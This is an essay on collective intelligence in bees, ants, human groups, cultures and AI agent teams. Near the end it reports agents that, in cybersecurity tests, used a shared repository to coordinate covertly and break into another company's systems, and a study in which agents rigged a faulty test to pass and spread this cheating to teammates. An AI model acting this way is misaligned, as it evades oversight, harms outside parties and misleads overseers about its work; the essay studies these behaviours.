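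If both tasks measured the same ability, animals that did well on one should tend to do well on the other. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, report that species' average scores on the two tasks were strongly correlated, but that a later analysis found no correlation among individuals. This could mean that the tasks measure different abilities, or that they measure individuals too unreliably for a correlation to appear. A single trial is very weak evidence of one animal's ability. Retesting has given mixed results. Australian magpies performed consistently on the cylinder task as juveniles and adults, but North Island robins didn't over the course of a year.

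The ranking of species also depends on the task. In the swing-door task, food lies behind one of two doors, and pushing that door knocks the food out of reach, so the animal has to open the other door and reach round from behind. Loyant and colleagues found that great apes, which are nearly perfect on the cylinder task, solved it only 24% of the time.

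## How insect colonies and human societies solve problems

The animals in those experiments worked alone, but many species also solve problems in groups, and a group can sometimes do what none of its members could do alone. In *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies*, Franks (1994) calls this ability in insect societies "collective intelligence". A honeybee swarm choosing a home is an especially clear example, because researchers can mark the bees involved and count how many favour each site.

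### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

When a honey bee colony divides, the queen leaves the hive with about half the workers, and up to 10,000 bees settle in a cluster on a branch. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, a 2006 article in American Scientist by Seeley, Visscher and Passino, describes how several hundred scouts then look for hollow trees while the other bees keep still to save energy. A good cavity holds more than 20 litres and has a small entrance several metres above the ground.

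A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward while shaking her body, circles back to the start and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site, and its duration indicates the distance. The better the site, the more circuits she performs. After her first visit to an excellent site, a scout often performs 100 or more, compared with about a dozen for a mediocre one.

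She then keeps revisiting the site, dancing about 15 fewer circuits after each trip. A scout that starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total, while one that starts with 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance therefore becomes a sevenfold difference in the total. Seeley, Visscher and Passino call this effect nearly exponential, but their numbers fit a quadratic better, since a scout that starts with $s$ circuits performs $s(s+15)/30$ in all.

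Individual scouts judge sites unreliably. In trials with a 40-litre box and a 15-litre box, scouts from the larger box danced an average of 89 circuits and scouts from the smaller one 29, but in both groups the standard deviation was larger than the average. The swarm can tolerate this because bees that follow a dance inspect the site themselves and dance for it only if they also find it good enough. No bee has to compare the sites, and *Collective decisions and cognition in bees* (1999) concludes that the swarm doesn't decide by direct comparison.

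To test how well swarms choose, researchers took them to Appledore, an almost treeless island off the coast of Maine. They put out four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box. The scouts never found the large box first, but the swarms chose it in four of five trials.

A swarm's search ends when enough scouts are at one site, a threshold called a quorum. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, found that scouts began preparing the swarm for flight once there were 10 to 15 or more bees at one box, even if other scouts were still dancing for the other box. Agreement among all the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient to end the search. In a later experiment, the researchers put five good boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out and took longer to reach a quorum at any of them. The four swarms took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was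 only one box.

Once the scouts reach a quorum, they run through the cluster making a high-pitched signal that causes the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. The warm-up usually takes an hour or more, which gives the remaining dancers time to agree. If they don't, the swarm takes off but fails to fly away and has to settle again.

### Stop signals and decisions in the brain

According to the 2006 article, poorer sites lose support because scouts lose interest and the best site attracts most of the uncommitted bees. Scouts also interfere with each other directly. In what researchers call a stop signal, a scout butts her head against a dancer while vibrating for about a fifth of a second. One signal rarely has an immediate effect, but several make the dancer more likely to stop dancing.

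In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley (2011) and five colleagues gave two swarms a choice between identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. Before the scouts reached a quorum, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. Afterwards, they received 185 and 210, about what one would expect if scouts signalled to dancers regardless of colour.

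A mathematical model explains why it helps to target the other side. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives equations for any number of sites. For two equally good sites, A and B, let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the shares of scouts committed to each, and $u$ the share committed to neither. Then

$$\frac{dx_A}{dt} = \gamma u + \rho u x_A - \alpha x_A - \beta x_A x_B .$$

The four terms represent scouts that discover A themselves, scouts that A's dancers recruit, scouts that lose interest, and scouts that give up after stop signals from B's supporters. The equation for $x_B$ is the same with A and B exchanged. Subtracting one from the other gives

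$$\frac{d(x_A - x_B)}{dt} = (\rho u - \alpha)(x_A - x_B).$$

If $\rho u$ is less than $\alpha$, any lead shrinks and the swarm gets stuck in a tie. If it is greater, the lead grows until one site wins. Stop signals don't appear in this second equation because they remove the same number of scouts from each side. But those scouts return to the uncommitted pool, which raises $u$, and the larger side then recruits more of them. Seeley and colleagues found that a low rate of stop signals leaves the model in deadlock, while a rate above some threshold makes it settle on one of the two equal sites at random. If one site is sufficiently better, the model swarm converges on it.

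Neuroscientists use similar models for simple decisions in the brain. In one task, a monkey watches moving dots on a screen and judges whether more are drifting left or right. One population of neurons accumulates evidence for "left" and another for "right". Each inhibits the other, the evidence leaks away over time, and the monkey chooses when one population reaches a threshold. Scouts correspond to neurons, their loss of interest to the leak, stop signals to inhibition, and the quorum to the threshold.

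This comparison has already led to a successful prediction. According to Millhouse and colleagues, James Marshall, one of the researchers in the stop-signal study, said at the Santa Fe workshop that the theory had implied bees would need some form of mutual inhibition. Researchers then found it, though Marshall said the details were not what he had expected. The comparison is limited to one kind of decision, because a swarm uses this procedure to choose a home, while a monkey uses its brain for many other things.

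Another difference is that a scout can grade her dance by quality, while a neuron either fires or doesn't. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) shows that a group can rank options even if its members can only answer yes or no, as long as they have different standards. If a group has ten members, one at each threshold from 1 to 10, an option of quality 7 gets seven yeses and an option of quality 4 gets four. The paper also reports evidence that colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* choose this way.

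A colony can also avoid mistakes that its members make. People who are undecided between two options often come to prefer one of them when someone adds a third that is clearly worse than it. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. *Transients as the Basis for Information Flow in Complex Adaptive Systems* describes experiments in which single ants choosing a nest showed this effect but their colonies did not. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, note that colonies also cope better than lone ants with many options. According to *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, these colonies don't usually rely on scouts that have visited several sites. This probably explains their advantage, because an ant that has seen only one nest can't be misled by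 comparing it with another.

### Ants and people with the same puzzle

A group's intelligence is usually hard to compare with that of its members, because they face different problems. Nobody can give the same task to a neuron and a brain, for example. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that both ants and people can do, alone or in groups. The ants and people had to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The load fits through only after a particular series of turns, and the obvious first moves are wrong.

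The researchers built the puzzle in several sizes with the same proportions. They tested longhorn crazy ants alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. The load smelled of food, so the ants tried to take it to their nest on the far side. The people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26. The researchers barred some of the human groups from speaking or gesturing, and had them wear surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces (Weizmann Institute, *Ants vs. Humans*, 2024). These groups could communicate only by pulling on the load's handles, much as the ants do.

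The ants did better in larger groups. Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, reads the paper's charts as showing that very few lone ants solved the puzzle, small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always solved it given enough attempts. He estimates that about 60% of people working alone finished within 13 attempts, compared with about 17% of silent groups and 75% of groups that could talk.

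People outperformed ants on average, and only the best ant groups did better than the worst human ones, so the popular summary that ants beat people is misleading. The surprising result is that cooperation helped ants a lot but people very little.

There is no evidence that any ant understands the puzzle. In the researchers' simulation, which reproduces the results closely, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls toward the nest for about ten seconds. After that, she mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. When 80 ants carry the load, a newcomer can't change the load's course much, so it slides along a wall until it reaches an opening, whereas a load carried by seven ants wanders about. Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term memory of the group. The direction of motion is an example of coarse-graining, since it summarises many recent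 pulls in a single variable, and the ants respond to it.

*Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) had found something similar with simpler obstacles. Ants that meet one begin to swing the load from side to side, which helps them get round it. The swinging depends on the conflict between ants that pull toward the nest and ants that follow the load's current motion. It would not happen if every ant knew the way to the nest and the load followed their average pull.

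The silent human groups had a different problem. Force sensors in the handles showed that a few people began to pull, and the rest quickly pulled in whichever direction won. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people chose the move they expected others to choose, even if they had a better idea themselves. This may have been reasonable, because a person who pulls alone toward the right answer achieves nothing. But it favoured obvious moves, which work badly in this puzzle.

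Groups of people who could talk spent tens of seconds discussing each attempt before making it. Dreyer and colleagues found that these groups did slightly better than individuals. Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that they performed about as well as their average member and no better than their best one. In both accounts, discussion did not reliably put the most capable person in charge.

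The result depends heavily on the task. In *Solving Pictorial Jigsaw Puzzle by Stigmergy-inspired Internet-based Human Collective Intelligence* (2018), which tested online groups of up to ten people, larger groups solved jigsaws faster. People can work on different parts of a jigsaw at once, but everyone carrying a T-shaped load has to move it in the same direction. This species of ant has also evolved to move large food items, while few people have practised carrying a large object in silence with 25 others.

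### When pooling judgements helps

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose that $n$ people, where $n$ is odd, each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

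As the group grows, this probability approaches 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if $p$ is below one half, so in the second case a larger group is more reliably wrong. The table also includes a group whose errors are not fully independent, because on half the questions everyone repeats the answer of a single source that is right 60% of the time.

| Members | Each right 60% of the time, independent | Each right 60%, one shared source for half the questions | Each right 40% of the time, independent |
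|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% | 2% |

With the shared source, the majority can be right at most 80% of the time, however large the group. If everyone used that source for every question, a majority of 101 people would be no more accurate than one person.

The same thing happens when people estimate a quantity and take the average. If each estimate has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two people have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

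$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, 101 people are about as good as nine independent ones.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing other people's estimates affects a group's judgment in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They asked 144 students factual questions on subjects such as population density and crime in Switzerland, and paid them for accuracy. Each person answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw none of the others' estimates, some saw the average, and some saw every estimate. Those who saw the others' answers converged and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. Their agreement would also have misled an outsider who took it as evidence of accuracy.

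Social influence can improve a group's estimates. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that this happened when people exchanged their estimates in a network without a central member. People whose first estimates were further off tended to revise them more, which moved the group's average closer to the truth. In a network where one person was connected to everyone, the group moved toward that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

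Honeybee scouts use dances to tell each other where to look for a nest site, but they judge each site for themselves. List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009) simulated swarms with and without these features and found that good decisions needed both. Without dances, too few scouts would visit the best site. If scouts copied dances without inspecting the site, a poor site that gained an early lead by chance could reach a quorum.

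A majority is also the wrong threshold when one kind of error is worse than the other. In the talk that Millhouse and colleagues summarise, Marshall used the example of meerkats, some of which watch for predators while others forage. A false alarm interrupts a meal, but a missed predator can be fatal. Suppose each of eleven animals notices a predator 40% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. A majority would notice a predator only 25% of the time, less often than one animal alone. If the group flees after three alarms, it escapes 88% of the time and flees needlessly only 1.5% of the time, both better than a single animal. These figures again assume independent errors.

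### When more communication hurts a colony

Relying on communication can leave a group worse off even when all the information is correct. The biologist Anna Dornhaus made this point at the same workshop, and the Santa Fe Institute cites it as a lesson for designers of AI collectives. A bee that needs food can search for it or wait for a scout to report back. If a bee takes an hour on average to find food, the first of two scouts will find some after about 30 minutes, and the first of 60 after about one minute. Waiting makes sense in a large colony, but in a small one the idle bees would often do better to search. Dornhaus also noted that bees in a colony of any size have less reason to wait when food is easy to find.

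How strongly insects respond to a signal also affects how a colony spreads out its foragers. Some ants are much more likely to follow a trail if it is slightly stronger than the alternatives, so the whole colony soon converges on one food source. This suits aggressive species, which can drive competitors away. Weaker species respond less sharply and spread across several sources, so they have somewhere else to feed if a stronger species drives them off one.

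Marshall described small robots that had to find the best of several sites. When they could communicate only with nearby robots, they chose well and detected when the best site changed. When any robot could reach all the others, they were much less likely to choose correctly. Less communication is not always better, however, since the silent people with the T-shaped load clearly had too little.

### Culture and the collective brain

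Human groups also pool what they know across generations. Someone who builds a kayak or does long division uses methods that many people developed over centuries and that hardly anyone could invent alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others call a society that accumulates knowledge in this way a "collective brain". They hypothesize that larger and better-connected populations sustain more complex technology, even if their members are no more intelligent as individuals.

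Henrich (2004) set out the reasoning in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, each of $N$ people tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most fall short, typically by an amount $\alpha$ that is larger for harder skills. But their results vary, with a spread of $\beta$, and occasionally someone surpasses the teacher by luck or experiment. The next generation copies that person. The average change in skill per generation is

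$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

More learners mean more chances of a lucky improvement. The skill grows if $N$ exceeds $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$ and decays otherwise. A skill with $\alpha/\beta = 7$ needs about 620 learners, while one with $\alpha/\beta = 9$ needs about 4,600. A population that falls from 10,000 to 4,000 would keep the first and gradually lose the second.

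Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) tested the hypothesis in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*. Participants in groups of two, four, eight or 16 learned to draw a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game, and could then learn from each other. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved it more often and were more likely to keep both skills. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work. But the game showed players how well each design had performed, so they knew whom to copy, which is often much harder to know in real life. In an earlier experiment with paper aeroplanes, Caldwell and Millen found no benefit from having more people to learn from.

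Human groups can also solve problems better when their members are only partly connected. In an experiment reported in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), players combined ingredients to discover remedies for an imaginary disease. Groups whose members could all see each other's work soon pursued the same line of discovery. Groups split into subgroups that had occasional contact pursued several lines and later combined them into better remedies.

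### The dispute over Tasmania and the islands

Henrich's main historical case was Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its population was probably around 4,000, and its people had one of the simplest known toolkits. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but evidence of both disappears by about 3,000 years ago. Henrich argued that the isolated population had become too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

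The anthropologist Dwight Read replied that the Tasmanians' tools suited how they lived. Hunter-gatherers generally make more elaborate tools where food is scarcer or the growing season is short, and people who often move camp have reason to carry less. On this view, the Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. Because Tasmania is a single case, it is hard to tell whether its people lost skills or changed their habits.

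Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the kinds of marine foraging tools in ten Pacific island societies. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The Trobriand Islands were an exception, with about 8,000 people but only 19 kinds. Ten societies is a small sample. Part of the causation may also run the other way, because better fishing could have allowed a population to grow.

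In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues disputed the wider evidence. They argued that the models make unrealistic assumptions about whom people copy, and that environmental risk explains differences in hunter-gatherers' tools better than population does. Henrich and others answered that the relevant population is everyone who exchanges ideas, which can be far larger than a single band or language group. This reply is fair, because $N$ in the model is the number of potential learners, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since archaeologists can seldom measure contact between ancient groups. The laboratory results and the evidence from the Pacific islands make some effect of population likely, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it.

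### Whether the group itself is intelligent

A group may solve a problem without being intelligent in its own right. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025) gives a definition of collective intelligence that covers any group that performs better than an individual, whatever the mechanism. The researchers tested elephants with a forked tube that could drop food from either of two exits. Pairs got the food 60.1% of the time, while an individual could get it 50% of the time by chance. But the pairs coordinated poorly, and one elephant that learned to cover both exits by herself got the food 61.5% of the time. The pairs meet the definition, although much of their advantage may just come from having two elephants at the tube.

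The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011) set a higher standard in *Group Agency*. In their account, an agent has goals and some representation of its surroundings, and it acts on that representation to achieve its goals. A group can meet these conditions, but its views must be consistent, which a majority vote doesn't guarantee. Suppose three people are deciding whether to approve a medicine, and all agree that they should approve it only if it is both effective and safe.

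| | Effective? | Safe? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but a majority believes the medicine is effective, a majority believes it is safe, and a majority believes the committee should reject it. To avoid this inconsistency, the committee could vote only on whether the medicine is effective and whether it is safe, then deduce whether to approve it. It would then approve the medicine, even though two of its three members oppose approval. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgement on a question can't always be inferred from its members' judgements on the same question, so we sometimes have to treat the group as an agent of its own.

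The deflationary reply is that three people followed a rule and nothing else happened. Kirk Ludwig, for example, analyses statements about what a group does as statements about what its members do. Robert Rupert argues that once we have described the members' thoughts and the documents they pass around, adding a group thought explains nothing further.

List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members and how they are organised. I think the deflationary reply proves too much if it stops there, because one could say the same about a brain and its neurons. A better test is whether a description of the group is useful even though it leaves out details about individual members. When fifteen bees are at one nest box, we can predict that the swarm will prepare to fly, whichever fifteen they are. Describing two elephants as a pair adds nothing if they just happen to be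 standing at different exits.

### A colony and a scientific community under each definition

A honeybee swarm does fairly well by William James's test. When researchers spread its scouts over five boxes, the swarm reached the same end by a slower route. Ant colonies can fail badly. Ants that follow a scent trail can end up walking in a closed loop, strengthening the trail as they go, and some starve.

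The swarm scores modestly on search efficiency. A random choice among the five boxes on Appledore would find the large one in one attempt out of five, whereas the swarms found it in four out of five. If search is measured by the number of attempts, the ratio is 4 and the score is $\log_{10} 4$, or about 0.6. The score would be much higher if the baseline were a random search of the whole island for a cavity. On Chollet's measure, the swarm's procedure would probably count for little, since bees inherit it.

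Under Krakauer and colleagues' definition, the swarm is a clearer case of emergence than an ant colony, because the scouts themselves respond to the number of bees at a site, and this number summarises many separate inspections. This supports calling nest choice an emergent capability. Emergent intelligence also requires breadth, and nest choice alone is not evidence of breadth.

A scientific community meets this requirement much better. Its theories are compact summaries that people apply to many problems, and its members can teach them in a few words. It is hard to decide how much of this intelligence belongs to the community, since individual scientists also understand and use the theories. The best evidence that some of it does is work that no member could do or check alone. For example, the 2015 paper that combined two experiments' measurements of the mass of the Higgs boson has more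 than 5,000 authors.

Legg and Hutter's definition also applies here, but choosing the reward is again a problem. Scientists want jobs and credit as well as true findings, so a community could score well if the reward is published papers and badly if it is reliable results. Choosing a reward is harder for whole societies. The political scientist Henry Farrell, whose talk Millhouse and colleagues also summarise, proposes studying democracy as a way of solving social problems with information from many perspectives. Some of those problems are disagreements about values, where members have not agreed on what counts as success, and measuring intelligence cannot resolve that disagreement.

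## Groups that include machines

Until recently, people did all the reasoning in a scientific community. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a review of experiments on people working with AI. AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as search engines and carry out many steps without help, did most of the work on the review. The three researchers wrote the protocol and checked samples. Models from OpenAI screened more than 15,000 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers, and a model from Anthropic rechecked some of their decisions.

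The Santa Fe Institute's categories of natural, artificial and collective intelligence overlap in this group. It is a collective with natural and artificial members, and the artificial ones learned mostly from text that other people wrote.

### A model as the product of many people

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should not treat large models primarily as intelligent agents. It compares the models with writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and with markets and bureaucracies, which also summarise and reorganise that knowledge. For example, the price of copper summarises conditions across the whole copper trade and leaves out the details. A manufacturer who sees the price rise will use less copper, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or demand has grown.

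On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Like a price, a model leaves out information. Farrell and colleagues expect it to be most accurate about situations that are common in its training data, and worry that this could make culture more uniform.

They describe intelligent agents as systems that act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and design new goals. They accept that a machine could do this in principle, but wrote in March 2025 that existing machines were very far from doing so and that scaling up large models would not help. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to see the models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

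The obvious objection is that these models now act as agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on tasks in shared codebases and markets. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) recounts a more alarming case from cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used a shared software repository as a message board. One agent issued hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters to find others willing to risk failing their own tasks for the group. Hundreds of agents became involved in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

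A language model can act as an agent when given tools and instructions, which a library catalogue can't do. The model's need for these additions doesn't make it irrelevant to agency, because a brain also needs a body before it can act. This comparison is one response to the objection that the agent is the whole system and that the model alone is still only a summary of text.

I think Farrell and colleagues are right about where a model's knowledge comes from, but wrong to treat this as an alternative to agency. A company is also a social technology, and it can be an agent under List and Pettit's account of group agents. A system that learns from other people can still add something new. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances depended on centuries of other people's work, as mathematicians do.

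### People working with AI

Experiments on teams of people and AI were common before the current models existed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations.

Combinations of people and machines did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever partner was better alone ($g = -0.23$). The losses came from decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options ($g = -0.27$). Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed an average gain ($g = 0.19$). That gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, because only 34 results were about creation, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

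It also mattered who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
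| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the review, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation for the hotel reviews fits this explanation. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, they would disagree about 48% of the reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements. Assuming people kept their answer whenever the AI agreed, they must have chosen correctly in only about 60% of the disagreements to reach a joint score of 69%, so they would have done better by always deferring to the AI.

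Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. The 2026 review covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and finds a similar pattern. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also include the AI's performance alone, the combinations fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The estimates from the two reviews are too uncertain to show that the shortfall has grown. Both reviews lag behind the technology because they include only published, peer-reviewed experiments.

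Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the division of work may not be the reason, because those experiments may also differ in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and concluded that people and AI may perform better together if the people are told whether each answer was correct and see the AI's explanations. This is plausible, since people would learn from feedback when to defer to the AI.

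If collective intelligence means that a group performs better than an individual, human-AI teams have it compared with a person working alone, but usually not compared with the AI working alone.

### Conversations inside a single model

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, by rewarding correct answers, to write out their working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this working often resembles a conversation among people with different views. They compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model from the same family on 8,262 problems. Even when the two models' working was similar in length, R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely to pose a question and answer it, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective.

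They then tested whether this helps. In a smaller model derived from R1, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with conversational surprise, as in "Oh!". The model was playing Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 by $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

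In another experiment, a small model rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to question and contradict itself more often. Models first trained on written dialogues learned faster than those first trained on monologues, solving about 38% of problems after 40 steps, compared with 28%. A model without either kind of training eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained models.

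This is good evidence that questioning and self-correction improve reasoning, but weaker evidence for a society. The same intervention that doubled accuracy also made the model check its results against the target about six more times per problem, which a person working alone might do. The researchers used another language model to count the "voices" in the reasoning. They validated it on transcripts of debates among two to eight people, so the validation didn't show whether it would recognise one person thinking aloud. The voices share one set of parameters, so a fact the model never learned is missing from all of them. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no side on whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that imagines one.

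### Teams of agents with the same computing budget

Separate agents can differ more than voices in one model, but a team usually also uses more computing power, so a fair test gives the team and the single agent the same budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested both on questions that required linking several facts, and limited the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) used for reasoning. At every budget large enough to allow useful reasoning, a single agent matched or beat the teams. On one set of questions, for example, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 500 tokens got 38.3% right alone and between 30.3% and 33.2% in five kinds of team.

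Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in front of it, and $M$ the messages that a team derives from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to information that the single agent already has and can use perfectly. Real models use long texts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive with a single agent when it fails to keep track of the information in its text. The theorem also doesn't cover teams whose members bring in new information. Honeybee scouts, for example, are useful because each has seen a site that the others have not.

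Pappu and colleagues tested a team of this kind, made up of three models from different developers. The team practised on 15 mathematics problems to learn how to organise its discussions, for example who should speak when and who should check the result. It then averaged 66.7% on five sets of new mathematics and physics problems. Working alone, its best member averaged 48.8%, or 58.7% when given about as much computing power as the team.

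Someone who always picked the best of the members' separate answers would have scored only 59.0%, so the team must have solved some problems that no member had solved alone. On one problem, one model found the key idea but miscounted, a second corrected the count, and a third checked the reasoning. Pappu and colleagues chose older models because stronger ones already get nearly everything right on several of these tests.

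The advantage also depends on whether the team can recognise a good answer. On tests of knowledge and logic, a second team produced at least one correct solution to 87.9% of problems but chose a correct one for only 72.8%. Across eight sets of problems, teams outperformed their best member by the most on those where correct reasoning was easiest to tell from incorrect.

The structure of the task matters at least as much. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and computing budget. In financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, the best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent. In a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent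 succeeded more than 45% of the time.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a simple model of the trade-off between using one agent and using a team. A single agent makes more errors as its material grows, while a team loses something each time one agent hands work to another. If the single agent's extra errors can grow larger than the loss from a handoff, splitting the work is better once the task is long enough.

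Users often care more about results than about equal budgets. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, had agents reconstruct programs they could run but whose code they couldn't see. Teams did better than one agent but cost three to seven times as much. The best use of extra agents was to explore what the program did before any agent wrote code. A strong lead agent that used cheap models only for this exploration got 47.5% of the benefit of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the added cost. Having cheap models write code made the result worse. This division of labour resembles a honeybee swarm's search, where many scouts explore at once, but here a single agent decides.

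Larger teams need more organisation. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and that coordination took more tokens in larger teams. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites an Anthropic report on a hundred agents that could interact only by sending each other messages. When the agents wrote computer-checkable proofs, about a dozen became sub-leaders between the lead agent and the rest. On a different task, agents running the same model formed no such hierarchy.

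### How cheating spreads through a team

A group gains little from its size if its members make the same mistakes, as when all the voters in a majority vote rely on one source. AI agents are especially prone to this because many of them may be copies of one model and read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this problem with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

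Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run tests on its code. One test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to satisfy a test. An agent could stay honest by submitting a correct solution or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making that test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

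Even when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given the same sentence. So the difference between agents alone and agents in new teams came mainly from the instructions, not from having teammates. The instructions don't explain the effect of seeing a teammate's cheat, because Vaid tested that in other experiments by changing only the contents of the record.

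An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents could learn from the record both how to cheat and that cheating was allowed, and a "rejected" label removes only the permission. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly when the cheat had no label. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled, compared with 82% if the record already listed it as accepted.

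Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds; when they posted warnings, it ended at 12%.

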